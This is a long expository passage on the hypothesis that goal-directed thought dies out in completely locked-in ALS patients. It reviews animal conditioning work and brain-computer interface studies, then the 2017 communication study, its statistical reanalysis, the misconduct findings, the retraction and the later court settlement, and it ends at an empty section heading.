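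An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would keep two groups of rats paralysed for weeks. From the first hour, one group would get rewards that depended on some response, while the other would get the same number of rewards at the same times, whatever it did. Researchers would then train both groups on a new response. If the lack of contingency impairs learning, the first group should learn and the second should struggle. If paralysis itself prevents learning, both groups should fail. The published failure in acutely paralysed rats looks more like the second outcome, because those rats had a contingency almost from the start and still didn't learn.

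### What a heart can and can't show about a brain

Even the claim that paralysis took something away from the rats depends on knowing that unparalysed rats can learn to control their heart rate directly. Nobody knows this, because a moving rat can always change its heart rate through its muscles, which is why Miller used curare. Perhaps no rat can learn a visceral response for a reward, paralysed or not. The failed replications would then show a limit on what rewards can train.

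A BCI relies on brain activity, which rewards can train in animals that aren't paralysed. In one experiment, researchers taught rats to poke their noses into a hole for food, then covered the hole and delivered food whenever a group of cells in the hippocampus fired fast enough. The rats ran about at first, then gave up most of their unnecessary movements. Within about half an hour, almost all of them were getting more food by firing these cells than they had by poking the hole. In another experiment, monkeys learned to strengthen a rhythm in the motor cortex without any visible movement or rise in muscle activity. These results show that movement needn't be part of the learned response, but they don't show what would happen under curare, because the animals could still move.

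According to Dworkin and Miller, Carmona used operant training to change the EEG of rats paralysed with curare and of normal cats. Learning to change EEG is much closer to using a BCI than learning to change heart rate is, and the result goes against Birbaumer's use of the rats. But it comes from the same period as the heart-rate results that nobody could reproduce, so it shouldn't count for much until somebody repeats it with modern equipment.

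### Birbaumer's best reply

Birbaumer could answer that the equipment can reward a response without the rat perceiving any link between the two. When a healthy rat presses a lever, it feels its paw move and hears the lever click before the food arrives, so it can connect these sensations with the food. A paralysed rat gets a burst of pleasant stimulation while lying still. It can't feel a slight change in its heart rate, and it has no movement to repeat. On the ideomotor theory, such a rat never forms an idea of the response. The failure to learn new responses and the loss of old ones would then both result from not perceiving the effects of one's own actions.

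This argument is better than the comparison with extinction, and it explains why classical conditioning survives, since the rat needs to perceive only the two stimuli. But it makes the history of failed attempts much less important. If a paralysed animal can't learn because it can't perceive what it is doing, it should have the same trouble on the first day as after a year. The remedy would be better feedback, such as a tone that follows the response from moment to moment. The hippocampus experiment also counts against the stronger version of the reply, because the rats learned to control the firing of their own brain cells without being able to feel it.

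Experiments on monkeys give Birbaumer better evidence than the paralysed rats that failure can suppress action. In the 1960s the psychologist Edward Taub cut the sensory nerves from one arm in monkeys but left the motor nerves intact. The monkeys could still move the arm but stopped using it. Taub proposed that their early attempts had failed and that they had learned to rely on the other arm, which he called learned non-use. This is much closer to extinction than anything in the curare experiments, because the monkeys gave up a response they already had and could still physically make.

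Taub then put the monkeys' good arm in a sling for several weeks, so they had to use the numb one to bring food to their mouths. After many failed attempts, they succeeded and began to use the arm again. Therapists now treat stroke patients the same way. A patient in CLIS who has given up might likewise need many sessions to start again. But the monkeys had given up on only one arm, and they still pursued food with the other.

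## Patients trained on brain-computer interfaces before and after complete paralysis

Birbaumer's own group produced much of the evidence on whether people in CLIS can learn to control a brain signal. In the 1990s, the group taught people with advanced ALS to write using only their EEG. When it tried to train patients who could no longer move at all, none of them regained the ability to answer even yes or no. Birbaumer attributed these failures to the extinction of goal-directed thought, but patients might fail for several other reasons.

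### Learning to spell with slow cortical potentials

The group presented its speller in *A spelling device for the paralysed* (1999). Patients operated it by changing their slow cortical potentials, the gradual voltage shifts in the EEG. Begley's news article from the week of publication, *thinking will make it so*, describes one of the first users, a former lawyer named Balzmann who had depended on a respirator and a feeding tube for four years. Six other patients in Tübingen were learning the same skill. In *The thought translation device* (1999), Kübler, Kotchoubey and colleagues trained three people with ALS for several months, after which two of them could spell words with the help of a language program.

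Iversen, Ghanayim and colleagues (2008) describe the training in *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*. Each trial lasts five seconds. For the first two seconds the cursor stands still, and the computer averages the voltage over the last half second to set a baseline. The cursor then moves from left to right at a constant speed while the patient steers it up by making the voltage more negative than the baseline, or down by making it more positive. If the cursor reaches the correct target, a smiley face appears for a fifth of a second. A run has 70 trials, and a training day has several runs with breaks between them.

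This is a very pure form of operant conditioning. The response is a voltage shift that the patient can't feel, and the consequences are a moving cursor and a smiley. Spelling this way is slow and prone to error, which gave Balzmann good reason to keep his letters short. To find one of 32 characters by repeatedly halving the set, a patient needs five correct choices, so each character takes at least 25 seconds. A patient who makes 90 per cent of choices correctly will get all five right 59 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, this falls to 17 per cent, so most characters would need correcting.

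Patients who mastered the skill could use it to write and to take part in learning experiments. In 2003 one of them wrote the longest message produced with a BCI up to that time, describing how he controlled his potentials and why his performance varied between sessions. Iversen and colleagues used the cursor to study learning in a 44-year-old man with ALS who could still move his eyes and, to a slight degree, one foot. He had to work out which colour went with which sign, for example blue with a dollar sign. After five runs, or 350 trials, he hadn't learned the pairs. The trainers then gave him two pairs at a time instead of three, and by the eleventh run he knew them all. He learned the next set, which paired colours with shapes, in two runs. He could also match signs with shapes, although nobody had taught him those pairs directly.

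If the trainers had stopped after the fifth run, they might have concluded that the patient couldn't learn new associations. They knew not to draw this conclusion because he could already steer the cursor almost perfectly when he had to match identical pictures, so he evidently saw the screen, understood the task and was trying. Nobody has this kind of baseline for patients in CLIS.

Birbaumer and colleagues later described the first two users of the 1999 speller as locked-in rather than totally locked-in, although *A spelling device for the paralysed* calls it a means of communication for "the completely paralysed", which sounds like CLIS. The speller is therefore not a counterexample to the extinction hypothesis, and shows only that people can learn to control a brain signal when they have almost no movement left.

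### The 2008 analysis

By 2008 the group had trained enough patients to ask whether performance declined as paralysis advanced. Kübler and Birbaumer pooled the results of 29 people with ALS and six with other severe neurological diseases. Most had controlled the interface with slow cortical potentials. Some more recent patients had used the P300 or the sensorimotor rhythm, an oscillation over the motor cortex that weakens when a person moves or imagines moving. Seven of the 35 were in CLIS.

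Across the whole group, more impaired patients did much worse. When Kübler and Birbaumer left out the seven patients in CLIS, the relationship disappeared, and it stayed absent when they added patients from other research groups. A cluster at one end of a scale can easily produce this pattern. For example, if 28 patients score around 75 per cent whatever their impairment, and seven at the far end score 50 per cent, a line through all 35 points slopes downwards even though a line through the 28 is flat.

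So performance seemed to drop suddenly at CLIS instead of declining with each lost movement. Birbaumer's explanation requires this pattern if a single working channel is enough to sustain goal-directed thought. The pattern is also some evidence against the disease gradually eroding the ability to use a BCI, because performance among the 28 patients should then have been lower in those who had lost more movement.

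Studies with so few patients could, however, miss a real decline in performance near the end of the disease. *A Comparison of Two Spelling Brain-Computer Interfaces* also reports no correlation between impairment and performance, but its two most impaired patients did worst with both systems. It cites another study in which the two most impaired of five paralysed patients did significantly worse than healthy volunteers. The usual rating scale for ALS doesn't help much here because patients can reach its lowest score while the disease is still progressing. All three patients of Okahara and colleagues scored zero on it, although one could still move his neck and eyes and another was about to lose her last eye movement.

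We also can't tell from a sudden drop which ability was lost. When the eye muscles fail, a patient loses the last means of communication and the ability to look at a screen and to blink, which keeps the eyes moist. The lack of contingency and the loss of sight therefore tend to begin together.

Birbaumer and colleagues mention a few other attempts from that time to communicate with patients in CLIS. Two patients had electrodes implanted over the left frontal part of the brain, between the skull and the membrane beneath it, but still couldn't communicate. A more hopeful study by another group used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygenation in 17 patients. In seven of them, an elaborate analysis after the sessions distinguished "yes" from "no" 70 per cent of the time. Birbaumer and colleagues objected that the study hadn't properly defined the criteria for being totally locked in, so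 some of the seven may still have had some movement.

### How much do seven failures prove?

If patients in CLIS have intact minds and intentions, and each has an independent chance p of learning to communicate with the equipment of the time, the probability that n patients all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the seven patients in the 2008 analysis, this is 0.08 if p = 0.3, and 0.48 if p = 0.1. All seven would therefore fail about half the time if only one intact patient in ten could have learned the skill.

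The conclusion therefore depends on p, which nobody has measured in CLIS but which was clearly well below 1. The visual speller was of little use to someone who couldn't see the screen, and *An auditory multiclass brain-computer interface with natural stimuli* describes the auditory versions as unsatisfactory. Only a minority of participants controlled slow cortical potentials or the sensorimotor rhythm with more than 70 per cent accuracy, the usual threshold for communication.

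Healthy volunteers are also a poor guide to p. Hill, Lal and colleagues (2006) quickly obtained usable signals from most people who weren't paralysed, but the same methods produced none they could classify from paralysed patients. Users of a later auditory interface from Lyon hear a voice saying "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and answer by attending to one of them. Gobert, Merida and colleagues (2025) report in *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* that 17 of 18 healthy volunteers scored above chance, but only two of seven patients with severe motor disability could control it. Three of the five who failed were locked in by a brainstem injury, which usually spares the cerebrum, so their failure probably doesn't mean they had stopped forming intentions.

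If we use the Lyon patients as a rough guide, p is 2/7, or 0.29, and the probability of seven failures in a row is about 0.09. But an estimate from seven people is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.71. Across that interval, the probability of seven failures in a row falls from 0.77 to 0.0002.

The seven results weren't independent either. They mostly came from one group using similar methods, and a flaw in these methods that mattered only in CLIS would have made all seven patients fail. If there is an even chance that the equipment couldn't have worked for anyone in CLIS, and p = 0.3 otherwise, the probability of seven failures is 0.54 instead of 0.08.

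The seven failures are some evidence for extinction. If extinction and an intact mind start out equally likely, and extinction guarantees failure, the failures raise the probability of extinction to about 68 per cent when p = 0.1 and 92 per cent when p = 0.3, where p is the chance that a patient with an intact mind succeeds. But this calculation leaves out every other explanation. Severe dementia would also guarantee failure, so the seven cases raise its probability just as much and can't be used to distinguish it from extinction.

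### Other reasons to fail

Loss of the senses is the simplest alternative explanation. Ramos Murguialday and colleagues concluded that they could reach their patient in CLIS only through hearing and the sense of limb position. But not all patients lose the same senses. Okahara and colleagues credit their patients' useful sight to meticulous eye care, and they cite earlier work that found intact visual pathways in other CLIS patients whose carers had looked after their corneas. Some of the patients in the 2008 analysis may have failed because of dry eyes.

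Short training is another possible explanation, since even the people with epilepsy needed dozens of sessions to control their slow cortical potentials well. Broken sleep makes learning even harder, because a trainer who can't tell when a patient is awake will give and withhold rewards at the wrong times. If a patient dozes through half of the trials, the link between effort and result is half as reliable, even if the equipment works perfectly.

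The amount of attention a BCI requires may also matter. Okahara and colleagues point out that slow cortical potentials, imagined movement and P300 spellers all require a lot of attention. They add that none of the patients in CLIS in the 2008 analysis had used a BCI based on a flickering light, which evokes a response in the visual cortex more or less automatically. A tired or mildly demented patient might be able to use this kind of BCI even if the others were too demanding.

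The most serious rival explanation is that the disease eventually destroys the parts of the brain on which consciousness depends. Gobert and colleagues examined two people with end-stage ALS who had lost control of their eyes. Five years after his first symptoms, the first patient's brain responses to sounds showed that he could still follow simple commands. About ten months later, he tried the Lyon interface twice, a week apart, and couldn't control it, even with slower sounds the second time. Two months after that, he no longer followed commands, and his brain no longer showed its earlier cognitive responses to unusual sounds. The second patient, whom the team examined once, eight years after onset, neither followed commands nor controlled the interface.

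Both patients had atrophied brains that used much less glucose than those of 37 healthy people, in the deep regions as well as the cortex, and neither had a normal pattern of wakefulness. Gobert and colleagues propose that some patients develop a "degenerative disorder of consciousness" after CLIS, which they regard as an extreme form of the frontotemporal dementia associated with ALS. They concede they can't prove that either patient was unaware.

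This explains some things that extinction doesn't. If a patient's intentions faded because nothing came of them, his brain should still react to an odd tone in a series, since that reaction never depended on getting what he wanted. But the first patient lost that reaction too. A defender of the extinction hypothesis could say that years of inactivity caused the low metabolism, and one scan of each patient can't rule this out, but they would have to explain why inactivity affected so much more than goal-directed thought.

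An abnormal scan does not prove that a patient can no longer think. Okahara's patient in CLIS had reduced blood flow across much of her frontal and temporal lobes but could still operate a BCI. Degeneration probably explains some BCI failures but not others, and nobody knows how many it explains among the seven patients reported in 2008.

Finally, ALS may weaken the signal while leaving the intention intact, because it damages the motor cortex, where two of the favoured signals originate. The best evidence for this comes from a woman who used an implant for seven years.

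### The Utrecht implant

Vansteensel, Pels and colleagues, in *Fully Implanted Brain-Computer Interface in a Locked-In Patient with ALS*, placed electrodes on the surface of a locked-in woman's motor cortex and a transmitter under the skin of her chest. To operate a typing program, she tried to move the hand on the side opposite the electrodes. The hand stayed still, but the attempt changed the brain activity under the electrodes, and the computer treated the change as a click.

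*Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2024) follows her for seven years. She used the implant at home without the researchers, and used it more as her eye-tracker became harder to control. From the sixth year she used it less, and she stopped when it no longer responded reliably. The researchers found no technical fault, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed that her brain was shrinking. They suggest that the disease had made the implant ineffective, though they consider other explanations plausible.

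Gobert and colleagues point out that she did not have CLIS. In their reading, she used the implant only to call caregivers and relied more on her remaining movements for conversation, and the implant failed at about the time those movements became unreliable.

Her history still casts doubt on the idea that a skill learned in LIS protects a patient from extinction. She had years of practice, and for most of that time she could call someone to her bed by attempting to move her hand. Her intentions had kept their effects as much as any patient's, yet she lost control of the interface. The shrinking of her brain is enough to explain the loss. Extinction may also have contributed if the signal weakened first and her attempts began to fail, but it adds nothing to the explanation that anyone could test.

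### Following patients into complete paralysis

If the extinction hypothesis is right, a BCI skill learned in LIS should carry over into CLIS, because the patient's thoughts keep having effects. The skill does last in patients who have not reached CLIS. *The use of P300-based BCIs in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes five people in the early and middle stages of ALS who did as well after a year as at the end of training.

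There are very few cases beyond that point. Ramos Murguialday and colleagues had 112 electrodes inside their patient's skull during the transition, which should have given them a much better signal than scalp electrodes would. Yet Okahara and colleagues report that the patient couldn't communicate reliably after entering CLIS. Whether this contradicts the prediction depends on how well the patient could control the system beforehand, since a skill that was never secure can't carry over. The patient's failing senses could also explain the result. But the case does show that a patient can be closely observed during the transition, with electrodes already in place, and still be unable to communicate reliably afterwards.

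Okahara and colleagues, including Birbaumer, had more success with a much simpler device, which used a single electrode at the back of the head and a flickering light. In each trial, the experimenter asked the patient either to attend to the light or to ignore it for 30 seconds. If the brain's response at the right frequency rose above a threshold for four seconds, the computer counted this as attending. Three people with ALS used the system over 27 months, with a median accuracy of 83.3 per cent.

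One patient, a 37-year-old woman, lost all movement six weeks after the study began. Two doctors independently diagnosed CLIS. Her eyelids no longer moved, so the team taped her eyes open and gave her eye drops. They placed the light about 15 degrees to one side so she could shift her attention to it without turning her eyes. Electrodes near her eyes picked up less than 3 microvolts, whereas a one-degree eye movement would have produced about 20, and the signal was unrelated to the task.

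She answered correctly in 78.9 per cent of 240 trials, far more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Her control was uneven, though, and in 13 of her 40 sessions chance could explain her score. The team didn't trust single answers to her family's questions, so they sometimes repeated a question. When asked whether she wanted to give her father a gift box of beer for Father's Day, she responded consistently all nine times. At her average accuracy, nine correct responses in a row would happen about one time in eight, so either she was doing better than usual that day or she was lucky. She died of a heart arrhythmia nine days after last using the system successfully.

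Her case fits Birbaumer's prediction, but she had hardly learned the system in advance. None of the patients had any BCI training before the study, and the team held one to four sessions a month, so she could have had only a handful before she was completely paralysed. Attending to a light also needs little learning, because healthy people can already do it and the visual cortex responds automatically.

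She didn't use it much afterwards either. Her 240 trials of 30 seconds add up to two hours over more than two years, not counting calibration and the family's questions. If she also tried and failed to signal to people ten times a day, only about 2 per cent of her attempts would have succeeded, and under the error-correction rule her readiness to try should have settled at around 0.02. Instead, she kept following instructions month after month, and Okahara and colleagues report that her accuracy rose over the first six months.

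Birbaumer could reply that she learned when trying was worthwhile. The researchers' arrival signalled that her thoughts would have effects for the next half hour, so the intention survived in those sessions, whatever happened to it in between. This is reasonable, and it matches how animals behave when a reward is available only at certain times. But if two hours of success spread over two years can sustain an intention, extinction is much weaker than the hypothesis requires. A nurse who notices a racing pulse and comes over once a week might also be enough to sustain it.

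Okahara and colleagues write more cautiously that attention and motivation may deteriorate in long complete paralysis, and they recommend starting with a BCI early. They also scanned the woman's brain before she began and six months later, and found that blood flow in the left thalamus had moved closer to normal. They suggest that using the BCI may have helped her brain compensate for the disease. Two scans of one person can't show that, since blood flow may change for many other reasons, but it would be worth checking in anyone who starts using a BCI.

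### Answering by touch

Guger, Spataro and colleagues (2017), in *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients*, tested a commercial system on 12 people with ALS, three of whom they classed as completely locked-in. Each patient wore small vibrating devices on both wrists and on the back or shoulder. Patients answered yes by silently counting the vibrations on one wrist and no by counting those on the other. The counted vibrations evoked a P300, which the computer used to identify the wrist. Each question took 38 seconds.

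Two of the three patients in CLIS answered questions with known answers, such as whether they had been born in Italy, with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy. If each patient answered ten questions, random guessing would match or beat the higher score about once in a hundred tries and the lower score about once in six. The true chances are somewhat smaller, because the system was designed to withhold an answer when the signal was unclear. The higher score is therefore fairly good evidence against guessing, while the lower score is weak evidence. Guger's company makes the equipment, and several members of the team worked there, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

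The healthy volunteers show how misleading one short test can be. One of the three got only one of five questions right in his first run, then all five in his second. If he had been a patient in CLIS with time for only one run, his failure would have looked much like those of 2008.

Success with this system doesn't meet the condition that Silvoni and colleagues set for refuting the hypothesis, because the patients didn't acquire a new skill through reward. The brain produces a P300 without training, and the system gave no feedback during the task. But to answer a question, the patient still has to understand it, decide on the answer, remember which wrist means yes and deliberately count the vibrations on one wrist for 38 seconds. If the 90 per cent score holds up, at least one person in CLIS could form an intention and carry it through, regardless of how that person would have done in reward-based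 training.

### Trying classical conditioning instead

Birbaumer's group hoped that patients in CLIS could still learn by classical conditioning, as the curarized rats had. Ruf, De Massari and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Classical Conditioning and Brain-Computer Interface Control*, give a reason for the rats' failure to learn from rewards that doesn't involve lost intentions. The experimenters kept the animals' vital functions constant, so a reward could not restore the body's balance and had little effect on learning. If this is right, the rats are a poor model for a patient whose reward is a letter on a screen.

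Ruf and colleagues tried to condition people's brains to respond differently to "yes" and "no". Healthy volunteers listened to hundreds of short German sentences whose last word made them true or false. After each true sentence they heard half a second of pink noise, a softer hiss, in the right ear, and after each false one they heard much louder white noise in the left ear. If the conditioning worked, a computer could read the answer from the EEG without the person having to learn to control their brain activity.

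Fourteen students took part in the first experiment. In the second, 18 other volunteers heard longer noises, a noise they had picked as the most unpleasant, or no noise. When Ruf and colleagues averaged the EEG over many sentences, the responses to true and false statements differed significantly. A conversation, however, requires the computer to recognize a single answer. With the most effective noise, the computer distinguished "yes" from "no" with 50.5 per cent accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

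The computer did somewhat better at distinguishing an answer from the resting EEG recorded before the sentence began, with 65.4 per cent for "yes" and 68.8 per cent for "no". These higher figures are no use for communication, because they show only that the computer could often detect that something had happened. Anyone who hears a sentence end will have a different EEG from someone waiting for it to start, with or without conditioning.

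Ruf and colleagues called the method a possible basis for further research. The following year, the abstract of *Habit learning and brain-machine interfaces (BMI)* went further, stating that semantic conditioning "may allow brain communication even in the completely paralyzed". The results from healthy listeners don't support so much optimism, because a method that can't separate yes from no in an alert student is unlikely to do so in someone with ALS who drifts in and out of sleep.

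The experiment also relied less purely on classical conditioning than the theory required. Ruf and colleagues told the volunteers to wait for the last word and then think "yes" or "no". Following that instruction requires forming an intention. A patient whose goal-directed thought had died out would presumably just hear the sentence and the noise. So even if the computer had read every answer correctly, we wouldn't know whether the method works in the patients the group designed it for.

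## The 2017 yes-or-no study and its retraction

In January 2017, Birbaumer's group reported that four people with advanced ALS had answered spoken questions by thinking "yes" or "no", while near-infrared sensors on their heads tracked changes in blood oxygen. Birbaumer said the results "overturn my own theory" that people in CLIS can't communicate (PsyPost, 2017). A computer scientist at the same university then reanalysed the data and found no sign of communication. Two committees found scientific misconduct, and the journal retracted the paper. The authors refused to sign the retraction and stood by their results.

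### Patients and procedure

Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues (2017) say in the abstract of *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* that two patients were in permanent CLIS and two were entering it. But in their descriptions of the patients, they class three as completely locked-in and only the youngest, patient W, as on the verge of it.

For each patient, the team and the family wrote at least 200 statements about the patient's life, in pairs such as "You were born in Berlin" and "You were born in Paris". In each nine-minute session, the patient heard 20 statements, half of them true, in the recorded voice of a relative or carer. After each one, the patient thought "ja, ja" or "nein, nein" for 15 seconds. Light sources and detectors over the front and middle of the head measured blood oxygen at 20 places, called channels.

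A program called a support vector machine then computed the boundary that best separated the oxygen patterns after true statements from those after false ones. Once it had performed better than chance in three training sessions in a row, the team used it to interpret new answers in real time, and the computer reported the answer it had recognized to the patient. The team saved open questions for last, using statements such as "You have back pain", where only the patient knew the answer.

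### The accuracy claimed

Chaudhary and colleagues reported correct response rates above 70 per cent. Their results for the sessions with feedback and open questions were:

| Patient | Age | No reliable communication since | Days above chance | Mean accuracy of the sessions above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 68 | 2010 | 3 of 4 | 78.6% |
| G | 76 | August 2014 | 4 of 5 | 78.8% |
| B | 61 | August 2014 | 2 of 2 | 75.8% |
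| W | 24 | January 2015 | 1 of 3 | 70.0% |

The last column leaves out every session that failed to beat chance, so the averages had to be high. Someone guessing in 20-question sessions would average 72 per cent if we counted only the sessions with at least 14 correct answers. But this selection doesn't explain why 10 of the 14 days beat the chance limit. Guessing should produce fewer than one such day.

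These scores also combine questions with known answers and open questions, which nobody can mark right or wrong. The team judged open answers by whether they were plausible, consistent over time and convincing to the family. They considered an answer sufficiently certain if the patient gave it seven times out of ten over a long period. If a family asked about back pain ten times, random answers would pass that test about a third of the time, because either "yes" or "no" could reach seven.

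Patients F, G and B had two open-question sessions each and, according to the paper, repeatedly gave positive answers about their quality of life. PsyPost reported that all four patients had consistently answered "yes" to "Are you happy?", but the team asked patient W no open questions because her accuracy was low. The team and her parents attributed the low accuracy to her emotional state.

The team also asked patients to move their eyes, if they could, and recorded the voltage beside the eyes. Chaudhary and colleagues write that these signals rarely separated "yes" from "no". Yet their table shows that the signals did so better than chance on 25 of 49 training days, including 12 of 17 for patient G and five of six for patient W. If those results were real, these two patients still had some control of their eyes and weren't completely locked in. If a fault in the analysis produced them,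 it could also have affected the results for blood oxygen.

### Spüler's reanalysis

Martin Spüler first raised his concerns as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Tübingen. In *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*, Spüler (2019) used the team's uploaded data to check two claims. The first was that blood oxygen differed on average after true and false statements. The second was that a computer could tell individual answers apart, which communication requires.

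Chaudhary and colleagues supported the first claim with a t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter around them. During peer review of Spüler's commentary, they explained that they had averaged the signal over all trials and then over all sessions. This left one "yes" curve and one "no" curve for each of the 20 channels, so the only remaining scatter was between channels. Because the channels are all on the same head and tend to rise and fall together, that scatter is tiny, and even a trivial gap looks highly significant.

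Suppose a woman wants to know whether playing the radio warms her kitchen. She hangs up 20 thermometers and averages each one's readings separately for ten days with the radio on and ten days with it off. The radio days happen to be slightly warmer, and all 20 thermometers show this. If she treats them as 20 independent pieces of evidence, she will wrongly conclude that the radio heats the kitchen. She needs to look instead at how much the temperature varies from day to day.

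Spüler showed the problem by shuffling the "yes" and "no" labels so that they were unrelated to what the patient had heard. A sound test should rarely show a significant difference in shuffled data, but the team's method showed one in all ten shuffles he tried. When he averaged over channels first and kept the variation between sessions, he found no significant difference between the real "yes" and "no" trials for any patient.

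He had earlier tried a different test, described in the *Appendix to “No Evidence for Communication in the Complete Locked-in State”*, which was published with a preprint of his commentary. He compared "yes" with "no" in each channel at 93 points in time, or 1,860 comparisons per patient. Since about 93 of these would fall below the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, he lowered the threshold to 0.000027. The smallest p-value in any patient was 0.0026, so none met it. This correction is very strict when neighbouring measurements are almost the same, so the test could have missed a weak but real difference.

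A weak average difference wouldn't have been enough for a conversation, though. The group's earlier experiment with healthy students had found such a difference in the EEG, but the computer still couldn't distinguish a single "yes" from a single "no". Spüler's check of the second claim is therefore more important. He divided each day's trials at random into ten blocks, trained a support vector machine on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each block had been the test once. The average accuracy was 49.4 per cent, and he reports that accuracy was not significantly better than chance on any of the 42 days.

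In the appendix, Spüler lists patient W's results in 20 columns, apparently one per session. Two of them beat the chance limit, at 70 and 70.5 per cent. The four patients have 56 columns in total, and guessing alone should produce two or three results above the limit.

Spüler couldn't reproduce the original analysis exactly because the paper omitted some of the classifier's settings. He could explain how the t-test had gone wrong, but not how the team had obtained accuracies above 70 per cent while the patients were answering.

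### The authors' reply

In their response to Spüler's commentary, Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer (2019) denied averaging the channels together and pointed out that they had plotted all 20 separately. This doesn't answer the objection that the test treated 20 related channels as independent. They don't mention the shuffled labels in the main text of the reply, but they describe a further analysis that they say shows a difference between "yes" and "no".

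They also argued that different classifiers naturally give different results, and showed this by applying three methods to patient B's data. This is true, but it makes the choice of method critical. A researcher who tries several methods on noise and keeps the best result will usually get above 50 per cent accuracy. To show that the original method worked, the team would need to choose it in advance and test it on new answers.

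Their best argument is that people in CLIS doze during the day, and a classifier trained partly on a sleeping patient will learn the wrong patterns. In three of the four patients, accuracy tended to be lower when the EEG contained more of a slow rhythm that can accompany drowsiness. Spüler's random blocks could have mixed alert and drowsy periods from the same day. But the team started a session only if the EEG was free of large slow waves, so the patients should have been awake at least at the beginning. If patients often dozed off later, the team's own classifier would have had the same problem.

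Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer admitted one error, which was uploading only 28 of patient F's 58 sessions, and they added the rest. Spüler's results for her therefore cover less than half of her sessions, but the missing sessions can't explain his results for the other three patients.

In *Thought-based interaction*, a separate commentary for the journal, Reinhold Scherer (2019), another BCI researcher, attributes the disagreement to methods and warns that confirmation bias can make people too optimistic about new evidence. He adds that missing detail makes an analysis harder to replicate.

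### The findings of misconduct

Spüler took his concerns to the University of Tübingen in spring 2018. On 6 June 2019, the university announced in a German press release, *Untersuchungskommission stellt wissenschaftliches Fehlverhalten durch Tübinger Hirnforscher fest*, that its commission had found scientific misconduct by two researchers. The release did not name them, but the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's largest research funder, later identified them as Birbaumer and Chaudhary.

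The commission found that the researchers had left out data without clear criteria, in some cases because the senior professor personally decided to, although they had written in the paper that they eliminated no sessions from the analysis. It also found that they had not disclosed the script needed to check the analysis, and that the number of days with data didn't match the published number for any patient. For one patient, they reported results for 12 days, but the commission received data for eight.

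The commission also learned that a former member of Birbaumer's staff had warned him in November 2015 that a correct analysis showed no significant results, four months before the group submitted the paper. It concluded that this and the undisclosed software suggested data had been falsified. The commission called for a retraction, an outside review of everything the two had published since 2014 and a contact point for patients and families. It asked the university to review Birbaumer's status as a senior professor, but the university didn't announce a dismissal in that statement.

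The DFG finished its own investigation that September. According to the DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), its committee found three misrepresentations. Birbaumer and Chaudhary had written that they filmed all of the examinations, but they had not. They had analysed some patients' data only in summary form, which gave a false impression of how much data they had. They had also left out a large amount of data from all four patients without making this clear. The committee also found a misrepresentation in the data published with the 2019 reply.

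The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants or acting as its reviewer for five years, and Chaudhary for three. It also said it would reclaim the part of Birbaumer's funding directly related to the two papers, and asked both men to retract them. It said it was not judging whether their ideas about communicating with patients in CLIS were correct.

They did not retract the papers, so the editors of PLOS Biology did so in December 2019. In their *Retraction* (2019) of the original study, the editors cite the two findings of misconduct as their reason. They add that the authors stood by their data, analyses and conclusions, and intended to challenge the investigators' reports in court, claiming that these contained errors. The editors withdrew the reply to Spüler in a second *Retraction* (2019).

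### The court case

Birbaumer sued the DFG in 2020, and the two sides settled in 2022 after a hearing at the Regional Court of Bonn. In the agreed text (DFG, 2022), both sides accepted that the DFG had conducted its procedure properly and according to its rules. The sanctions against Birbaumer would end on 1 January 2023, more than a year and a half early. The court made no final finding on the allegations of misconduct, and each side kept its own opinion of them.

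Shortly before the settlement took effect, the news site STAT quoted Birbaumer as saying "We won the case" and that the retraction would have to be lifted. The DFG rejected this, saying the case was still open at the time. The settlement does not overturn the findings or require the journal to restore the paper.

Some commentators had also said that a new study by the same team, in which a patient with implanted electrodes spelled sentences, rehabilitated Birbaumer. The DFG criticized this as well. Whether that patient communicated doesn't depend on who was right about the 2017 data.

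### What this means for the hypothesis

Even if the 2017 results had been sound, they would have refuted only part of the extinction hypothesis. In their introduction, Chaudhary and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly speculative" and accept that a single case of operant BCI learning in CLIS would disprove it. But they designed their task to avoid that kind of learning. The patients already knew the answers, and thinking "yes" was supposed to be as effortless as nodding in a conversation.

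The paper later states that patients had to control the timing of their answers and that the task required voluntary control. This description seems more accurate than the earlier one.

A patient who thinks "ja, ja" for 15 seconds after each of ten statements is following an instruction, which takes an intention. A sound result would therefore have been evidence against the claim that intentions die out, but it would not have shown whether patients in CLIS can learn a new skill from rewards.

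Patient F would have been the most important case because she had been unable to communicate since 2010, which left years for even a slow extinction to occur. Patient W had lost contact with her parents only recently, so her answers would have told us little about a slow decline.

The retraction removes a reason to reject the hypothesis but adds no reason to believe it, so the hypothesis is back where it stood before January 2017. Even if we count the four patients as failures because Spüler found no usable signal, those failures, like the seven in the 2008 analysis, mean little unless we know how often a patient whose goal-directed thought is intact would succeed with the equipment. The team tested no healthy volunteers in this study, and so many data are missing that we can't even be sure what the four patients did.

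Spüler notes that the dominant EEG rhythm slows in CLIS, and suggests that the patients' thinking or consciousness may be impaired. He doesn't attribute the failures to extinction. Chaudhary, Pathak and Birbaumer reply that the normal, faster rhythm is no sign of consciousness. They say treating it as one is medically dangerous, because doctors could misdiagnose unconscious patients as conscious. They suggest that the rhythm may slow simply because a ventilated patient no longer breathes through the nose. They also say that their patients had shown electrical signs of cognitive processing in other tests, whose results they hadn't included in the 2017 paper.

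Some evidence against extinction doesn't depend on the retracted study. The woman whom Okahara and colleagues followed into CLIS could still answer questions by attending to a flickering light. Spüler also disputes the results from the vibrating wristbands. The team tested nine patients with only ten questions each, and after correcting for nine tests, he considers none of the scores significant. If we correct only for the two patients in CLIS, the higher of their scores remains significant, with a p-value of about 0.02.

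## The implanted patient who spelled sentences

The best evidence that goal-directed thought can survive in CLIS comes from a German man in his early thirties, who learned to spell sentences by changing how fast a few of his brain cells fired. Chaudhary and colleagues published his case in 2022. Two investigations had already found misconduct in the 2017 study by two members of the team, Chaudhary and Birbaumer, so this evidence needs careful checking.

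### From eye movements to electrodes

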